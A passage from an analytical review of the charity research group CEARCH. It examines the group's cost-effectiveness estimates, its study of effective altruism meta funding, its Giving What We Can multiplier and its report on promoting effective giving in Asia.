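| 30–50x GiveWell, 2025 | CEARCH | Its grants |
| 9–15x GiveWell, 2025 | Tan, after correction | Its grants |

The first estimate doesn't match the 1,700 DALYs per USD 100,000 that CEARCH gave for it in the job advertisement. CEARCH's *Marginal Expected Value of Educational Streaming Advocacy to Boost Productivity*, a spreadsheet on grouping pupils by ability, uses a GiveWell cost of USD 4,601 per life saved, or about 637 DALYs averted per USD 100,000. Averting 1,700 DALYs is only 2.7x that figure. To reach 10x, CEARCH would have to avert about 6,400 DALYs, or save more than 200 lives, per USD 100,000.

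CEARCH did not explain the difference in either document. It may have taken the two figures from different versions of its calculation, or made a mistake. Either figure could be wrong, so the advertisement is poor evidence for 10x.

The rise to 60x is also hard to assess. CEARCH had made some progress by then, recommending salt policy and obtaining preliminary commitments from funders to donate based on its charity evaluations. But its estimate for salt policy had fallen to a tenth of the original figure. In the later version of its profile, Charity Entrepreneurship again gives CEARCH's own estimate as 10x.

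CEARCH called Charity Entrepreneurship's 8x figure an external analysis that supported its own. Charity Entrepreneurship had trained and funded Tan, so the analysis was external only in a limited sense. The two multiples also measure different things, because Charity Entrepreneurship's is relative to the leading causes in effective altruism and CEARCH's is relative to GiveWell's charities.

The 30–50x figure for grants matches CEARCH's estimates for salt and soda policy, so it seems to be an estimate for the kind of project CEARCH funds rather than a measure of results in the Philippines or Ghana. Tan's correction for GiveWell's stricter methods reduces it to 9–15x, and he stressed that even this was highly uncertain.

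CEARCH's cost-effectiveness can differ from that of the grants it works on. Suppose CEARCH spends USD 100,000 on salaries and other costs, and this causes donors to move USD 100,000 from GiveWell's top charities to projects that are 10x as cost-effective. The extra good is nine times what a GiveWell top charity could have done with CEARCH's budget, so CEARCH is worth 9x. If the donors would have funded the same projects anyway, CEARCH's work on those grants is worth nothing.

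By the same reasoning, grants at 9–15x would make CEARCH worth 8–14x if it moved as much money as it spent. This is close to CEARCH's own figure of 10x, but it relies on Tan's estimate for the grants and assumes that none of the money would have gone to similar projects without CEARCH. It also leaves out the mental health money, which is the larger amount.

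## Research on charitable giving and the turn to Asia

In 2024 Tan began to study how to raise money for good causes, in addition to how to find them. He argued that many highly cost-effective charities in global health and animal welfare need money more than anything else. If so, donors may do more good by funding effective giving, which means persuading others to donate and to choose charities by how much good they do.

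### Who funds effective altruism's own organisations

Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors who support meta charities, commissioned CEARCH to find out which kinds had too much money and which had too little. *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* (Tan, 2024) put total meta funding at USD 109 million in 2021, USD 193 million in 2022 and USD 117 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave about 71% of this, so its decisions largely explain the rise and fall.

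Over the three years, CEARCH counted USD 121 million for developing talent, USD 92 million for prioritization research and only USD 13 million for effective giving. Most of the rest went to general community building. The effective giving figure is probably too low, because CEARCH classed nearly all grantmakers as research organisations, including some, such as Founders Pledge, that also persuade people to donate. A small share is also weak evidence that effective giving is underfunded, since fundraising may need less money.

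In its *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, CEARCH also criticised EA Funds, a large grantmaker in the movement, for poor leadership and slow decisions. An EA Funds employee replied that most of this was incorrect or misleading. CEARCH had attributed views to the leadership based on notes from one informal call, without checking them or sharing a draft. The employee agreed that EA Funds was slower than it wanted to be, but thought other funders were no faster. The employee's objections don't affect the report's funding totals, but they make its interview findings less reliable.

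### Giving What We Can

Tan worked much more closely with Giving What We Can, which he evaluated next. The organization promotes the 10% pledge, a public promise to give a tenth of one's income to effective charities. It shared its data with CEARCH, and CEARCH declined to be evaluated by Giving What We Can that year to avoid a conflict of interest.

Tan wanted to estimate the giving multiplier, which is how much money each dollar spent on fundraising brings to effective charities, excluding what people would have given anyway. CEARCH measures this money in equivalent donations to GiveWell's top charities, so a multiplier of 10x means that each dollar raises the equivalent of $10 for those charities. In CEARCH's *GWWC’s Giving Multiplier* (September 2024), Tan estimated a multiplier of 13x for additional money given to Giving What We Can in 2025. He had first published an estimate of 14x,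 but corrected it after finding an error in how he had counted the ten largest donors.

CEARCH has since changed its spreadsheet, *GWWC Cost-Effectiveness*, and the result is now 10x. It starts from the USD 3,851 a year that it expects a new pledger to record in donations, and multiplies this by:

- 0.78, because people give less than they record.
- 0.45, the share they would not have given without Giving What We Can.
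- 0.56, because some of the charities they choose do less good than GiveWell's.
- 8.4, the number of years they give, after discounts for such things as inflation and global catastrophes.
- 1.34, to include people who give without recording it.

The result is USD 8,659 per pledge. Multiplying this by 1,095 new pledgers and adding the very largest donors and people on shorter trial pledges brings the total to USD 12.4 million. CEARCH then makes ten adjustments. In by far the most important one, it assumes that Giving What We Can will raise the first 70% of its budget anyway, so a new donor pays for part of the last 30%. CEARCH assigns 10 units of benefit to the first tenth of the budget, 9 to the second, and so on down to 1, for a total of 55. The last three tenths account for 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units, or 11% of the benefit. After all ten adjustments, CEARCH expects USD 2.18 million in donations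 at a cost of USD 210,000.

Tan admitted that this sliding scale was not scientific, though Giving What We Can's own guess for the last 30% was similar. The multiplier would be 0x with every important input at its lowest and 100x with every one at its highest. One commenter, Nuno, got a range of 0.2x to 30x and thought the most important question was how much pledgers would have given anyway.

CEARCH's cost estimate now looks too low. CEARCH based it on Giving What We Can's average spending in 2020–2022, but Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* put annual costs at about 2.5 times that level, and its *2025 Impact evaluation* put 2025 costs at USD 2.3 million. CEARCH's forecast of new pledges was close, since Giving What We Can gained about 900 in 2024 and 24% more in 2025. But if the last 30% of the budget costs USD 690,000, the benefits in the spreadsheet amount to only about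 3x.

Giving What We Can's estimates of its own multiplier have also fallen, from 30x for 2020–2022 to 6x for 2023–2024 and 7x for 2025. These are averages for all its spending, so extra money would do less if returns diminish, as CEARCH assumes. In *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can*, Vasco Grilo used different models of pledgers' giving and estimated an average multiplier of 8x to 9x for 2023–2024.

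Much of the disagreement is about whether pledgers keep giving. Tan found that donations from people who pledged in the same year rose by about USD 35 a year, an increase not statistically distinguishable from zero, so CEARCH assumed that giving stays flat. With newer data, Giving What We Can found that average giving falls because many people stop recording donations. Only about 30% still record them after five years, and surveys did not clearly show that most of the others still donate. This counts against both CEARCH's assumption of flat giving and its upward adjustment for unrecorded gifts.

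After seeing some of these data in 2025, Tan told Grilo that he was no longer sure of the exact multiplier but still thought Giving What We Can probably raised more than it spent. The later figures support that weaker claim.

Outside checks like this are rare. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, found that Founders Pledge was the only impact-focused evaluator covering meta charities. Because a few large donors account for much of the money, Tan also advised Giving What We Can to reach company founders before they become rich and to hire staff to approach wealthy people.

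### Effective giving in Asia

CEARCH studied effective giving in Asia partly to find projects to fund, and partly to learn whether the increasing time it spent advising Asian philanthropists was worthwhile. Tan (2025), in *[Intermediate Report] Effective Giving in Asia*, noted that the region has more than 1,000 billionaires and could give over USD 700 billion if it gave at American rates. He chose to study Singapore, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, which are rich and which CEARCH knows relatively well. At the time, none of them had an organisation promoting effective giving to the public.

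CEARCH reviewed academic research, interviewed experts, surveyed global health charities and looked at the records of existing fundraisers. Its *Deep Report on Effective Giving in Asia*, published in January 2026 and since updated, estimates that promoting effective giving in Asia averts the equivalent of 8,106 DALYs per USD 100,000, or about 10x. This only just meets CEARCH's threshold for recommending a cause.

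The estimate starts from the value of one pledge, which CEARCH puts at USD 20,000 in donations to GiveWell's charities for a typical pledge and USD 14,000 for one in Asia. Pledging can also lead people into the effective altruism community and then into more useful careers. CEARCH values this effect at USD 800 in general and USD 700 in Asia, where it expects people to be less willing to leave prestigious jobs.

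CEARCH expects 62% of the money from Asian pledges to be additional, meaning that the pledgers would not otherwise have given it effectively, compared with 35% for mostly Western pledgers. This difference alone would raise the value of a pledge from USD 20,000 to about USD 35,000, so the other differences must together cut it by about 60%. CEARCH expects Asian pledgers to be less likely to give and less concerned with effectiveness. Tan had earlier cited research suggesting that Asian donors are less willing to give abroad and rely more on trust than on evidence.

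CEARCH expects a fundraising organisation's appeals to wealthy people and institutions to bring in perhaps 90% as much as pledges do, and other donations from the public to bring in about 20% as much. An organisation that wins one pledge in Asia would therefore raise roughly USD 14,000 from the pledge, USD 12,600 from wealthy donors and institutions, and USD 2,800 from the public. Adding USD 700 for talent brings the total to USD 30,100. To reach 10x, the organisation could spend at most about USD 3,000 per pledge. The true limit would be lower, because CEARCH also discounts for diminishing returns and for its own bias.

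For comparison, Giving What We Can spent about USD 2,100 per new 10% pledge in 2025, counting all its costs. So a new organisation in Asia would have to win pledges almost as cheaply as an established one, in countries where CEARCH expects people to be harder to persuade.

CEARCH has changed its mind a good deal about what a pledge is worth:

| Estimate | Typical pledge (USD) | Pledge in Asia (USD) |
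|---|---|---|
| CEARCH, evaluation of Giving What We Can | 8,659 | – |
| CEARCH, intermediate report, August 2025 | 36,000 | 15,000 |
| CEARCH, deep report, as updated | 20,000 | 14,000 |
| Giving What We Can, 2025 evaluation | 15,000 | – |

The last row is not fully comparable. Whitfield (2026) explained to commenters on *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* that Giving What We Can classes each charity as either effective or not, while CEARCH allows for differences among effective charities.

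Between the two Asia reports, CEARCH cut its estimate of the value of a typical pledge by almost half, but of an Asian pledge by only 7%. It first expected wealthy donors and institutions to bring in twice as much as small donors, but now expects them to bring in slightly less than pledges alone. The overall estimate still stayed at about 10x. Rounding may hide part of the change, but other inputs probably became more favourable.

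A commenter named Lorenzo asked how USD 20,000 compared with the USD 100,000 that Giving What We Can expects a pledger to donate, and why CEARCH assumed 16 years of giving instead of 35. Tan replied that Giving What We Can's larger figures were before discounts, and that its value after discounts was USD 15,000. Lorenzo also noted that CEARCH's 35% for additional giving was barely above Giving What We Can's 33%, although Asian pledgers were thought to be less likely to give effectively without the pledge. Tan explained that 35% was the general figure and that the figure for Asia was 62%.

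### Can it work?

The experts CEARCH consulted were pessimistic about promoting effective giving in Asia, especially in Japan. Charities told CEARCH they found it hard to raise money there from people outside effective altruism. Charity Entrepreneurship had already tried and failed to start a fundraising organisation in East Asia. Tan's main concern in the intermediate report was a lack of suitable staff, particularly in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, where the effective altruism community is small. Across Asia, more than 70% of social organisations have trouble recruiting and keeping staff, according to *Asia's US$753 billion philanthropic potential remains unrealized, Doing Good Index 2026 finds*.

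CEARCH thought fundraisers could reach East Asian students while they are at British and American universities, and that donors reluctant to give to strangers abroad could support good projects nearer home, such as the Asia Centre for Health Security in Singapore. It also pointed to three successful organisations. Charity Box had persuaded many people in mainland China to pledge 1% of their income, EA Hong Kong had raised significant sums cheaply through its website GiveWise, and Impactful Giving had organised donors in India.

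Of these, only EA Hong Kong works in one of the five places CEARCH studied. Charity Box asks for a tenth as much as the 10% pledge, and Impactful Giving has had more success with wealthy donors than with the public. The groups' records suggest that some Asians will give effectively, but they are weaker evidence that many will take the 10% pledge.

CEARCH declared a conflict of interest, since it does this kind of work itself, and applied a discount to offset any bias. The discount was a reasonable precaution, but Tan had to judge how large to make it and how much weight to give the pessimistic experts. CEARCH was optimistic partly because it considered itself extremely well connected in Asian philanthropy and able to help new organisations. That may be true, but an outsider should check it. Graham Nelson, who promotes effective giving in South Korea, agreed with the intermediate report, but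 he has a similar interest in the result. He also saw a lack of leadership and coordination, and proposed a steering group.

Another commenter, Sanjay, had expected more about India, where the law requires large companies to donate 2% of their profits and they can help very poor people without giving abroad. Tan answered that Impactful Giving had found it particularly hard to get the Indian public to donate. This was one reason CEARCH chose richer countries, where an ordinary person could plausibly give a few thousand dollars a year. His answer explains why CEARCH left India out of a study centred on personal pledges, but it doesn't address corporate giving.

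### Advising donors

CEARCH recommended that Charity Entrepreneurship and Giving What We Can help start new organisations in Asia, and that donors fund both new and existing ones. More money may be available for this now than when CEARCH surveyed meta funding. Moore reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) raised its annual budget for careers and effective giving from about USD 10 million to about USD 30 million in 2026, though it is unclear how much will go to effective giving.

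On its AVPN profile, CEARCH offers the donors it advises help with strategy, fundraising and measuring impact, and access to its contacts. Tan also promotes giving among effective altruists. At a conference in Singapore, he advised a mostly early-career audience to try for jobs in the movement, but to consider donating from an ordinary job as a fallback. He thought the fallback was especially relevant to people in poorer countries, who find it harder to move to Britain or America to work in the movement.

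The clearest result of CEARCH's contacts in Asia is in animal welfare, which its own grants don't cover. In 2025 Tan introduced Impactful Giving to the Upadhyaya Foundation, an Indian funder. The two then started the India Animal Welfare Funding Circle, a group of donors who assess charities together but make their own decisions. CEARCH only made the introduction. India Animal Fund says in *We open pathways to build sustainable food systems* that it helped conceive the circle and that Impactful Giving runs it. In *Animal welfare gets a funding circle*, Minhas (2026) reported initial commitments of 140 million rupees (about USD 1.5 million) from backers including Impactful Giving, the Upadhyaya Foundation and Coefficient Giving.

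In its first round, which ended in March 2026, the India Animal Welfare Funding Circle received 314 applications, and donors gave about USD 585,000 to 17 organisations. Shelters and other direct care made up 26% of the applications but received 4.5% of the money, while research made up 14% and received 29%. Some donors seem to have changed where they gave, while others mostly carried out decisions they had already made. CEARCH credits Impactful Giving with a positive giving multiplier because of the circle, but its size depends on the number of donors who changed where they gave. The organisers plan to ask donors in the second round whether they would have funded the same charities anyway.
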